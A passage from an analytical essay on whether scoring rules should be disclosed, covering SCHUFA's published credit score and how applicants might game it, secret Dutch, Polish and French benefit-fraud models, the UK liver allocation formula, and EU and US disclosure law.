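This grouping is a judgement about likely behaviour, and the people Björkegren and colleagues asked to forecast such behaviour in Kenya were not good at it. But some of the possibilities are clear from the published rules. A man who applies for credit cards in March, June and September gets no points for that criterion. If he makes the same three applications within 28 days, SCHUFA counts them as one and gives him 82 points, though his finances are the same. SCHUFA also gives 99 points to someone with at most one credit check from outside banking and none to someone with four. A shopper who knows this can pay in advance instead of by invoice to avoid a credit check.

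SCHUFA encourages some of this by advising people to make their applications within a limited period and to take one large loan instead of several small ones. Bundling applications isn't always gaming, because someone who compares three offers before choosing one card is no riskier than someone who takes the first offer. The 28-day rule corrects an error for the person comparing offers, but it also hides a warning sign when someone who urgently needs money applies everywhere in the same month.

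The new score gives these inputs less influence than the old one. SCHUFA reports that credit inquiries counted for 40 percent of its previous score for banks and count for about 20 percent now. It attributes the change to the growth of online shopping and comparison websites, not to gaming, but the change also reduces the benefit of timing applications.

People could also game the debt criteria. SCHUFA gives 9 points to people without an instalment loan and 19 to those who have repaid one, so someone could take out a small loan just to repay it. She would gain only 10 points, though, and she would get 0 for that criterion while the loan was running and lose points for new borrowing. SCHUFA also awards 55 points to someone who guarantees another person's property loan, the same as for having one. If the woman with 741 points guaranteed her brother's mortgage, her score would rise to 796 even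 though she had taken on a risk. The bank would have to accept her as a guarantor first, and few people would take on that liability just to raise their score.

The age criteria are hard to improve quickly, and with some of them, trying to do so lowers the score. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a credit card but none for the first six months after they get one. Someone who takes out her first card therefore loses 24 points for the card and another 35 for the application, 59 in all. A year later the card earns 23 points, still one fewer than having no card. A card held for 15 years earns 81 points, even if it is never used. The oldest bank contract earns the full 69 points only once it is 20 years old.

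SCHUFA also prevents one version of the American trick, buying a place on a stranger's current account, because an account that a person uses but does not hold has no effect on their score.

Hard-to-fake inputs can still be unfair. SCHUFA gives 94 points for 20 years at the same address and none for the first seven months, so a nurse who moves for a job loses points however reliably she pays. In the AfD parliamentary question *Transparenz, Nachvollziehbarkeit und Kontrolle von Bonitätsscores durch Auskunfteien*, Peterka, Meyer-Soltau and colleagues (2026) asked the German government for its view of a consumer demand to exclude characteristics with no direct connection to payment behaviour. Such a ban might remove the address, one of the harder inputs to manipulate, and leave the rest of the score more exposed to gaming.

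### The first months

According to Huertas, SCHUFA says that the new score predicts defaults well and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this. Huertas reports no supporting figure, such as the share of borrower pairs that the old and new scores each rank correctly. SCHUFA does say that 83 percent of people stay in the same class under the new score, while 9 percent move up and 8 percent move down. The two scores therefore mostly agree, but these figures don't show which is right about the other 17 percent.

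Accuracy could fall for two reasons. Going from 250 data points to twelve may discard useful information, and publishing the points may lead people to change their inputs. Only the second loss would result from transparency, because it depends on the people being scored knowing the rule. The customers' tests could have detected the first, but they are weak evidence about the second because companies could try the score from April 2025, almost a year before its public launch.

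Many applicants still face a score they cannot calculate. SCHUFA says about 25 percent of the customers that buy its scores use the new one, including eight of the 100 largest, and it expects about 50 percent to use it by the end of 2026. The rest may use the older industry scores until the end of 2028, partly because banks must notify their supervisor and get approval before switching. Lenders also set their own cut-offs, and Jäger notes that banks often check income and spending themselves. The woman with 741 points can check SCHUFA's addition, but she may not be able to tell why a particular bank refused her.

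In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) examines complaints that its advice centres received from March to May 2026. The report describes people whose ratings fell when the new score was introduced, although their finances had not changed, and who got only general answers when they asked why. One man had more than 300,000 euros available and no debts, but a score of 695. None of the twelve criteria measures savings, so the score may correctly apply a rule that he considers wrong. Because the criteria are now published, he can dispute the rule itself, which he could hardly do before.

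Other complaints are about correcting errors. One man wanted SCHUFA to correct how long he had lived at his address, and it asked him for an official certificate that he would have to pay for. This requirement would stop people from gaming the score by inventing a longer stay, but it also makes honest people pay to correct their records. Another man reported that he asked for a correction in early April and had heard nothing by early May.

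Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to consider their score before switching banks or phone providers. Anyone who stays with an expensive provider to protect their score pays more without becoming a better borrower, much like the qualified applicants in the mathematical models who must reach a higher cut-off. The federation selected striking cases and warns that they cannot show how common these problems are.

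### How gaming would show up in the data

Neither SCHUFA's claims about accuracy nor the complaints measure gaming. A free website, *Your credit score, finally understandable*, already offers tips for improving a score and a 24-month forecast, but its existence does not show that anyone has raised a score without becoming a better risk. Defaults also take time to appear, and a loan granted in the week of the launch will not have a full year's record until March 2027.

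SCHUFA could look for earlier signs in its own records. If people are aiming for the top class, unusually many should land just above 776, as Colombian families did just below 47. Some totals are more common than others because points come in fixed steps. SCHUFA could allow for this by applying the new rule to its files from 2024, before people could see the points, and comparing the two patterns. It could also check whether people have begun to bunch their applications into 28-day periods.

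Bunching would show that people had responded, but not that lenders had lost anything as a result. To test for a loss, SCHUFA would need to compare how well each criterion predicts default before and after publication. Suppose the default rate rises from 2 to 3 percent among people with no recent applications and falls from 6 to 5 percent among those with three or more. If the gap in default rates between people with and without a past default stays the same, applicants have probably learned to time their applications. A recession would more likely raise default rates in all the groups.

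The older secret scores will remain in use until 2028, but they would make a poor comparison group because they also draw on credit inquiries. The old bank score gives inquiries about twice the weight that the new score does, so people who time their applications to raise their new score will distort the old one as well.

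## Court cases and audits of hidden scores in benefits and organ allocation

SCHUFA published its points under some pressure from the courts. Several European governments kept the rules of their scores secret and later had to defend them before a regulator, a court or parliament. Two Dutch systems looked for errors and fraud in benefit claims, a Polish one sorted unemployed people into groups, and a French one picked families for checks. By contrast, the British formula for allocating donated livers was public, but critics still found a serious problem in it.

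### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office, then part of the tax authority, used a model to score applications for childcare and rent benefits before it paid them. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020 by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the childcare version. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these examples on several dozen inputs, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and produced a score between 0 and 1. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, in principle including all those above 0.8.

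These officials could not see which inputs had raised a score. They did not know the score either, according to a letter to parliament from the junior minister responsible for benefits (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Allegheny County also hides its score from investigators, to avoid biasing them, but the minister did not give this reason when describing the Dutch checks.

An official who knew that a distant nursery had raised the score could have asked about the nursery. Without knowing this, she had to check the application against the legal requirements and ask the family for documents if something looked wrong. If the family did not send them, or the office failed to record them properly, she might cut a benefit the family was entitled to. The minister acknowledged that this had happened. The office also retrained the model on the results of these checks, so a benefit wrongly cut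 over a missing document could become a training example of an incorrect application.

One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In the May 2018 version, the scores for the two answers differed by nine points. According to the minister's letter, staff had included this input partly because a gang had fraudulently claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians. They had also found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality, some of whom had trouble applying.

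The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to childcare benefit depends partly on living in the country lawfully, but the model had no input for lawful residence. It treated every foreigner as a higher risk, including those whose right to the benefit was not in doubt.

### How the nationality input came to light

The regulator had received a tip-off about nationality in April 2017 and asked the tax authority about it. In July the tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. It withdrew that answer in April 2019. By the end of its investigation, the regulator had demanded documents four times, visited two offices and obtained eight versions of the scorecard, which lists the inputs and their points.

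The benefits office had also told the national Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that a second nationality was not a reason for selection. This was true, because the model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality like any other Dutch citizens, but the statement left out the input that mattered. Anyone who read the scorecards could see that input, but an overseer who can only ask questions has to ask exactly the right one to learn about it.

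The input lasted so long partly because of secrecy and partly because an overseer who knew about it had no power to order a change. According to the minister's letter, the deputy ombudsman questioned the input in 2013, the year the model began. After hearing the office's explanation, the deputy concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The office kept the input until October 2018, then removed it from the childcare model because it no longer helped to predict errors. The data protection authority could impose penalties, and Computable reports that it fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros over the handling of nationality data.

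Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) called the model racial profiling. The Dutch government objected that asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen does not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied that nationality becomes a risk factor when people get different scores depending on their answer. It also criticised the office for not telling parents that a model had selected them, which left them unable to contest the selection or claim discrimination.

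Amnesty's report led a member of parliament to demand the model's publication. In November 2021 the government released more than 70 documents about it, and the following month the state secretary for finance answered a request for the inputs and their weights. In April 2022 the state secretary sent parliament an analysis of the people the model had selected, which drew attention to the age of the applicant's citizen service number as another input. Dutch residents receive this number at birth or when they first register, so an adult with a recent one has probably moved from abroad. The office had removed nationality from the model but had also been using a proxy for it. The regulator's findings had concerned nationality itself, and this second input entered the debate only after the wider disclosure.

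### How much harm the Dutch model did

The model was one part of a much larger scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Strict rules forced families to repay large sums for small mistakes, and officials also searched for suspects by nationality without using the model. Amnesty reports that a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality once led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants of that nationality.

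The benefits office later tried to measure the model's own effect. Its *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) counts almost 93,000 applications that the model selected, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of them. The model was meant to find errors, but officials could also cut a benefit because documents were missing, so the figure does not show how many of the applications were wrong.

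The office also compared how its staff had treated applicants selected by the model and those selected in other ways. For childcare, it used people who received large benefits as the comparison group.

| Childcare applications in the sample | Selected by the model | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 600 | 600 |
| Office asked for documents | 448 | 499 |
| Applicant did not reply fully | 221 | 197 |
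| Office then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |

The office found no sign that it had treated applicants the model selected more harshly than others, and it had treated them better when it came to reminders. But it sent no reminder to about two-thirds of the selected applicants who had not replied fully, so the process may still have been unfair even if it treated both groups similarly. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable.

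The office's own staff reviewed the files under the supervision of two outside professors, and they did not judge whether the model had been right to select anyone. The results therefore suggest that the model did not make officials harsher, but they are not evidence that it chose the right people. Only about 4 percent of selections led to a formal objection, but this is weak evidence that the rest were fair, because applicants did not know what had triggered the check.

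### The SyRI judgment

Another system, SyRI, combined records from different Dutch public bodies to flag people for investigation of possible benefit, allowance or tax fraud. The authorities used it in what they considered problem neighbourhoods. When civil-society groups sued, the state refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, explicitly arguing in court that people who knew them could game the system by adjusting their behaviour.

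In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges accepted that the state has a legitimate interest in fighting fraud, but objected that nobody could check how it was doing so. The two sides disagreed about what kind of system SyRI was, and the judges could not settle the question because the state had not given them information they could verify. The law also did not require the state to tell people that it had produced a risk report about them.

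The court objected to a secret model without other safeguards to make up for the secrecy. It did not decide that every fraud model must be public, and it might have accepted a secret one that an independent body had inspected.

The state's argument would be stronger for some inputs than for others, as with the email address and the missed payment in the loan example. The state disclosed none of its indicators, so the court could not tell which ones people could manipulate.

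The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. The case exposed a lack of checks but did not show whether SyRI picked out the wrong people. The wider dispute has continued, and in May 2026 NL Times reported that a Dutch commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### Poland's three groups of unemployed people

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a score to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile I were expected to need little help, and people in profile II could apply for a wide range of training and job programmes. People in profile III had almost no access to regular programmes but did not have to look for work.

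The score came from 24 questions. The job centre's computer already held the answers to eight of them, such as age and education, and a clerk filled in the rest during an interview. According to GISWatch, a digital rights publication, each answer earned 0 to 8 points. More points meant the person seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to work, then weighted the totals and compared the result with fixed cutoffs.

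The clerk had to choose from prepared answers, even when a question sounded open. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. Someone who was caring for a parent and also had a bad back could have only one of these recorded. The possible answers to another question, about what people would do to improve their chances of finding a job, included working without a contract, which Polish labour law does not allow.

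The labour ministry refused to publish the scoring because it expected unemployed people to manipulate their answers. This was a reasonable worry, since people can easily change what they say in an interview. But secrecy did little to protect some of the questions. Anyone could guess that it was unwise to say they would do nothing to find work, and this was the only answer to that question that the ministry treated as a bad sign in its handbook.

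According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, officials also justified the secrecy by presenting profiling as a scientific and technical matter, which hid that it changed people's rights to receive help.

### What clerks and courts did about the Polish score

Clerks could override the result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early figures showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider a decision in detail, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if it turned out to be wrong. Accepting the result was also easier because clerks had to give reasons only for an override.

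The override rate probably understates how often clerks disagreed with the profiles, because some chose interview answers that would produce the profile they wanted, much as the Wisconsin caseworkers did with their ratings of foster children.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. In 2016 an administrative court confirmed that the rules were public information because they affected who received public services. The law required job centres to offer help suited to each person's needs, but documents released through this and later requests showed that the ministry had set the formula to put about 20 percent of people in profile I, 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in profile III. Jobseekers and clerks could not have learned this from individual results. In 2015 the ministry changed the targets to 15, 70 and 15 percent without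 telling the public, and estimated that this would affect more than a tenth of unemployed people. Because the ministry had moved the boundaries, someone could get a different profile with the same answers.

The ministry presented the result of a quota as an assessment of the person. Limited funds may force a ministry to ration training, and it can use a quota to do so. But if it had published the quota, people could have argued about the budget instead of trying to prove they were employable.

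Access to the documents also let researchers examine the method. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded that the data were unreliable and that the ministry had misapplied a psychometric model, a statistical tool for measuring traits such as attitudes. They also found that the ministry had fitted the formula to its prior assumptions instead of to the results of its analysis.

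In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system on narrower grounds. The government had used a ministerial regulation to specify which personal data it would use, but the constitution required an act of parliament. The government ended the profiling the following year. Neither court decided whether the score sorted people well. The government could in principle have met the tribunal's objection by getting parliament to pass a law with the same list of data.

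### Old versions of the French score

France's national family-benefits fund (CNAF) has used a score since about 2010 to choose which claimants to check for overpayments. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net asked for the score's code. The fund refused to release the version in use, saying that claimants could use it to avoid checks. The group obtained two older versions, used until about 2018, and published them in late 2023.

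In those versions, having a low income, being out of work, or receiving disability benefit while working raised a person's score. Campaigners called this discrimination against the poor. The fund was looking for overpayments from any cause, including honest mistakes. People on low incomes may make more of these mistakes because they claim benefits that require frequent declarations of earnings. The score could be accurate on average and still subject the poorest families to far more checks than others.

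The danger of gaming seems small for most of these inputs. A claimant could lower her score by reporting a higher income, but she would then lose benefits. She cannot easily change whether she is disabled or unemployed. The fund could have published the current version, leaving out any inputs that are easy to change.

Releasing old versions of the code gives little help to anyone trying to avoid today's checks, as long as the inputs have changed, but it also gives critics little evidence about those checks. When La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and other groups asked France's highest administrative court in October 2024 to stop the fund from using the score, they had to base much of their case on code that the fund could say it had replaced.

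### A public formula for livers

Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, has used the Transplant Benefit Score to offer most donated livers. The formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to estimate how much of the next five years the patient would live with the transplant and how much without it. The score is the difference between the two estimates, and the patient with the highest score generally gets the first offer. The organisation published the formula, so doctors and researchers could calculate scores for real or imagined patients.

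They found that younger patients rarely scored high enough. The figures in this example are invented.

| Patient | Expected years without a transplant, out of five | Expected years with a transplant, out of five | Score, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Aged 62 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

The older patient gets the liver, and would get it even if the younger one were certain to survive the five years after a transplant, because the younger patient's score could not rise above 1.4. She might live another 40 years with a new liver, but the formula counts only the first five. Doctors also reported implausible scores for some patients with cancer.

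NHS Blood and Transplant defended the scheme by pointing out that fewer people were dying on the waiting list. Both sides could be right, because a formula that favours people who will die soon without a transplant should reduce deaths on the list, but may also disadvantage younger patients who would gain more years in the long run. How to weigh these effects is a moral question, and because the formula was published, people could see that the choice of a five-year limit had partly settled it.

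Although the formula was published, the disadvantage to younger patients became a national news story only in late 2023, more than five years after the scheme began. Few patients can work through a formula with 28 inputs, so specialists had to check it. They could identify both the disadvantage and its cause without going to court.

### Whether gaming followed disclosure

Most of these cases cannot show whether people would have gamed the score, because outsiders learned the rule too late.

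| System | When outsiders learned the rule | Was that rule still in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits model | Late 2021 | No, the office last used it in 2019 |
| SyRI | The court case did not reveal it | No, the state abandoned the system |
| Polish profiling | From 2016 | Yes, until 2019 |
| French benefits score | 2023, for versions up to about 2018 | No, the fund had replaced them |
| UK liver score | From the start of the scheme | Yes |

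Among the benefit systems, Poland's offers the best chance to test for gaming. Researchers could use job-centre records to check whether people's interview answers shifted after the scoring became public. If many more people suddenly gave the answers that earned the fewest points but found jobs no faster than before, they were probably gaming the score. Researchers would also have to look for shifts in the other direction, because some people registered mainly for free health insurance and might have preferred profile III, which did not oblige them to look for work. A similar comparison over time revealed the manipulation of Colombia's poverty score.

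In organ allocation, the doctors who enter the data are best placed to game a score. Most of the inputs to the British formula are test results and medical facts, which patients cannot easily change. But a scandal that emerged in Germany in 2012 showed that doctors can falsify such data. Hospitals there used a different published score for livers, and doctors had manipulated records to move their patients up the waiting list. Some had reported dialysis that never took place, which raised a patient's score because dialysis indicates failing kidneys.

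Hiding the German formula would not have helped much, since any liver specialist knows that kidney failure makes a patient's condition more urgent. Inspectors could catch a false report by comparing it with the hospital's dialysis records.

### Why scandals say little about the average hidden score

The Dutch and Polish cases are good evidence that secrecy can allow a fault to last, because in both an organisation kept using a rule that it found hard to defend once outsiders could read it. The Dutch regulator received a false answer when it asked about nationality, and the fault became clear when it obtained the documents. Polish jobseekers could not object to the quotas because they did not know about them.

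These cases cannot show how often hidden scores go wrong, because people investigate the ones that draw complaints. Suppose governments use 200 hidden scores, of which 20 are seriously faulty. Complaints lead investigators to 15 of the faulty scores and five sound ones. Three-quarters of the scores they investigate are faulty, compared with a tenth of all those in use. Someone who read only the investigators' reports would greatly overestimate how often hidden scores are faulty, and would not know about the five faulty ones that drew no complaints.

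Comparing hidden scores with published ones has a similar problem. Published formulas may appear to have more faults because their faults are easier for outsiders to find. The liver score might have looked flawless if NHS Blood and Transplant had kept it secret and released only the number of deaths on the waiting list.

A study avoids this bias for the system it covers if researchers plan it before they know how well the score works, as they did with the trial in Northampton County. To estimate how common faults are, a government could have auditors inspect a random sample of its scores, whether or not anyone had complained. If they inspected 40 of the 200 in the example, they would expect to find about four with a serious fault. They would need to check the scorecards and a sample of case files rather than rely on the agency's answers. The Dutch tax authority's first answer would have led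 them to count its model as sound.

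## Rules on who may see a score

An auditor usually needs legal authority to inspect a government's or a lender's scores. The EU's AI Act sets duties according to how risky an AI system is, and its Digital Services Act governs online platforms. In the United States, Regulation B specifies what lenders must say when they refuse credit. The UK has a transparency standard for algorithms in central government. Each of these rules discloses only part of a scoring rule, and only to a particular audience.

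| Rule | Who gets information | Duty, in the rule's words |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using a high-risk system | Enable them "to interpret a system's output" |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who oversee the system | It "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | "Clear and meaningful explanations" |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Platform users | Set out "the main parameters" |
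| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Regulators and approved researchers | Access to data on "systemic risks" |
| Regulation B | Refused borrowers | The "principal reason(s)" |
| UK transparency standard | The public | A published record, with exemptions |

### The AI Act and its new dates

High-risk systems under the AI Act include those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. Article 13 requires the company that builds such a system to tell the organisation using it how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Article 14 requires that the staff who oversee the system be able to disregard or reverse its output.

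People need time and information to make good use of a right to override. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. They distinguish staff who correct single outputs, developers who watch for problems across many cases, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. A call screener needs the file for the call she is handling, while a developer looking for racial disparities needs thousands of results but no names. Giving them different access can therefore make sense even where nobody would game the score.

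Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets a person ask the organisation that made a decision what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, this right applies even when a human made the final decision. The data-protection rule behind the SCHUFA rulings, by contrast, covers only automated decisions. Article 86 doesn't mention the score, the weights or the cut-off.

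Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one standard for high-risk systems.

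Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed part of the Act. A bank could argue that its score will not legally be high-risk until December 2027.

If a private lender's system is on the market before the high-risk rules begin, the rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives the lender a reason to leave an old model unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

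The amendments also clarify that equality bodies and other rights agencies can get documents by asking the national authority that supervises AI systems, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. The Dutch data protection authority found in the childcare-benefits case that documents are better evidence than answers to questions. This route adds an intermediary, but rights agencies keep any power they already had to ask a company directly.

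### Platforms, loans and government tools

Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, a platform must tell its users which criteria matter most in its recommendations and why. Under Article 40, regulators can order platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. Approved researchers can also obtain unpublished data from these platforms if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure.

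A platform can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to supply the data. The procedure for unpublished data opened in October 2025. It is for research into broad risks, such as harm to elections or children, so a seller who thinks a marketplace has ranked her unfairly cannot use it to check her own score.

In the United States, Regulation B entitles a refused credit applicant to an individual statement of the specific reasons, but the statement can be short. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her, and that the lender need not explain how a factor counted against her. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered that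 score.

These rules make no exception for inputs that are easy to game. If the email address was a principal reason for refusing the woman in the loan example, an American lender would have to tell her so, and she could register another. She would still not learn the weights or the lender's cut-off. The commentary requires the real reason even when its connection with repayment isn't obvious, and gives the age of a car as an example. A lender that can't risk revealing an input therefore has to stop relying on it.

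The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks central government departments to publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. A department can withhold details that would enable people to game the tool, on grounds similar to those in freedom-of-information law. This is reasonable for some fraud checks, but the department that runs the tool is the first to judge the risk, and outsiders who cannot see the inputs are badly placed to challenge that judgement.

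### Decision-makers as agents of the public

Cofone and Strandburg think that this judgement should not be left to the decision-maker. Their 2026 article applies the principal-agent problem from economics, in which an agent acts for a principal who cannot see everything the agent does. The public is the principal, and a benefits office is clearly its agent. They argue that a private lender or employer is also the public's agent for some purposes, because laws against discrimination and unfair treatment give it duties to the public.

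The agent's interests can diverge from the public's when it designs the score. It may spend too little on accuracy because nobody outside can tell how much better the score could have been. It may also focus on reducing the errors that people will blame it for. Newspapers may report on a judge who releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but probably not on one who detains a harmless defendant. The article cites a predictive-policing program whose predictions were false alarms more than 99 percent of the time. Police departments would complain if the program missed a crime, but the people it wrongly flagged had no say in buying it.

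The agency that made these choices also decides whether anyone may examine them, so Cofone and Strandburg expect it to exaggerate the danger of gaming and the value of its trade secrets. Automation does not remove the conflict. When Amazon built a tool to screen CVs, discretion moved from the recruiters to the people who chose the training data, and they trained the tool on the company's past hiring, which had favoured men.

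Cofone and Strandburg treat a bank as an agent of the public, though they accept that the extent of such duties is contested. Their practical conclusion doesn't depend on this view. A lender's warnings about gaming should be checked because the lender knows much more about its score than anyone else does, and the applicants it wrongly refuses bear much of the harm from its mistakes.

### Trade secrets

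The usual defence of trade secrecy is that companies would invest less in better models if competitors could copy them. Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument for some commercial products, and it is more plausible for a product that a company sells to many customers. The argument does not apply to a model that a government writes for itself, since taxpayers have already paid for the work. It is also weaker when a supplier builds a custom model under contract, because the supplier can include its costs in the price.

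Ordinary trade secrets also have limits that have little effect on scores. A competitor may legally take a machine apart to see how it works, or invent the same thing independently. It can't easily do either with a credit score, because the decisions are scattered among thousands of borrowers and only the lender knows who repaid. The secret can therefore last long after the lender has recovered its investment. Patents, confidentiality agreements or a delay before disclosure could protect the investment with less secrecy.

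The article finds trade secrecy most defensible for very accurate models and hardly defensible for poor ones, because competitors would gain little by copying a poor model. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how much a company invested in its model. The German furniture shop's combined score put about one pair of customers in four in the wrong order, yet it did better than the bureau score alone. Where outcomes are hard to predict, an expensive and useful model may still have mediocre accuracy.

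### An error profile that would shift the burden

Cofone and Strandburg want decision-makers to start by publishing an error profile, which counts wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately for each social group. They give the example of a model that is right in 90 percent of cases overall, but in 97 percent of cases for one group and only 65 percent for another. These figures are consistent if the second group makes up about 22 percent of cases. The table applies them to 1,000 invented loan applicants.

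| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 780 | 220 |
| Would repay | 600 | 150 |
| Wrongly refused | 12 | 60 |
| Wrongly approved | 11 | 17 |
| Correct decisions | 757 (97%) | 143 (65%) |

The lender could truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy, but it refused 40 percent of the people in group B who would have repaid, compared with 2 percent in group A. Under the proposal, this pattern creates a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the lender has to rebut. It might do so by showing that credit bureaus hold less information about group B and that better data would cost more than society would gain. If the explanation fails, a regulator could order disclosure in stages, perhaps beginning with the data sources and ending with the weights, which an auditor would see.

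Even a careful lender can make unequal errors across groups. Suppose a score gives every applicant a default risk of either 5 or 20 percent, and these figures are correct in both groups. The lender refuses everyone at 20 percent, which is 10 out of 100 people in group A and 50 out of 100 in group B. Of those it refuses, 8 in group A and 40 in group B would have repaid. The lender has therefore turned away 9 percent of the good borrowers in group A and 46 percent in group B.

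Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proved in the mid-2010s that this kind of conflict is unavoidable with an imperfect score when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. The presumption allows for this, because the lender may answer it by showing that its predicted risks are correct for each group. A regulator could save time by asking for that evidence along with the error profile. Applicants can't use either to alter their files.

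Not every agency agrees that such figures are harmless. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a British government department's assessment had found bias in a model for vetting benefit claims. The department had blacked out which age groups the model wrongly flagged more often, saying it wanted to stop fraudsters gaming the system. An ordinary claimant cannot change her age, but a gang that files claims under stolen identities could pick people whom the model rarely flags. For fraud checks, an agency might therefore have to show some group figures only to an overseer. This exception would make little sense for a mortgage lender that verifies its customers' identities.

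### Who counts the errors

Under the proposal, the company that designs a model would calculate its error profile, and the organisation that uses it would publish the result and the method, with each assessing its own work. New York City has had a similar rule since 2023. Employers that use automated hiring tools must commission an independent audit and publish how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

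An organisation also needs to know who belongs to which group. American lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending. European law restricts the use of data such as ethnic origin and health. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let more organisations use such data to find and correct bias, including those that use high-risk systems and those that build or use other AI. They may do so only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

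The hardest problem is that many errors are never recorded. The lender in the table would never learn that it had wrongly refused 60 people in group B, because it gave them no loan to repay. It would know only about the borrowers it had approved, so its records would include only 28 of its 100 mistakes.

Cofone and Strandburg give three answers. First, a decision-maker that cannot estimate its errors has failed a minimum standard, and policymakers might ban the system. Second, the share of each group that gets a good decision can be seen even without the true outcomes, and a marked difference between groups could itself create the presumption. Third, a duty to publish error rates would make organisations collect the missing data.

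The second answer is the weakest, because a difference in approvals may reflect a real difference in risk. The third is more promising, if the law specifies how to collect the data. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and use their repayments to estimate how many others it had wrongly refused. It would lose money on some of these loans. An agency that cannot run such an experiment, such as a child-protection service, could have experts review a random sample of cases in depth, though the experts may also be wrong.

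### The secret formula for tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service already has a sample of this kind, because it audits some taxpayers at random to learn how much tax people fail to report. It keeps its methods for choosing other returns to audit secret, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, a team that included Stanford researchers and Treasury economists, were allowed to study its records. They published the results in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023).

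The tax agency does not record race, so the team estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods. The team found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low incomes.

The researchers used the random audits to look for the cause, simulating different ways of choosing which of these claimants to audit. Picking the returns with the most unreported tax would not have led to more audits of Black claimants than of others. The disparity tended to grow when the simulated agency tried to avoid audits that found nothing, or looked for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. An inspector who only checked whether the formula used race would have missed the problem, which seems to lie in what the agency was trying to achieve.

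In 2023 the agency's commissioner acknowledged the disparity, and the agency said it would substantially reduce audits of people claiming the credit. The public learned about a serious fault and its likely causes without learning how to avoid an audit. This is good evidence that restricted access can work, though here the government chose to cooperate. An agency with more to hide might have refused, which is why it matters that Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets European regulators compel platforms to provide access.

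### Leaks, paid auditors and staff who enter the data

Everyone who can see a secret rule might leak it. If each of 20 recipients independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18 percent. This supports Google's concern about giving its spam scores to competitors, but is a weaker argument against admitting a single auditor. The organisation's own staff can also leak, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook. An organisation can limit the damage by having auditors examine old cases on its own computers, and by changing the gameable inputs after a leak.

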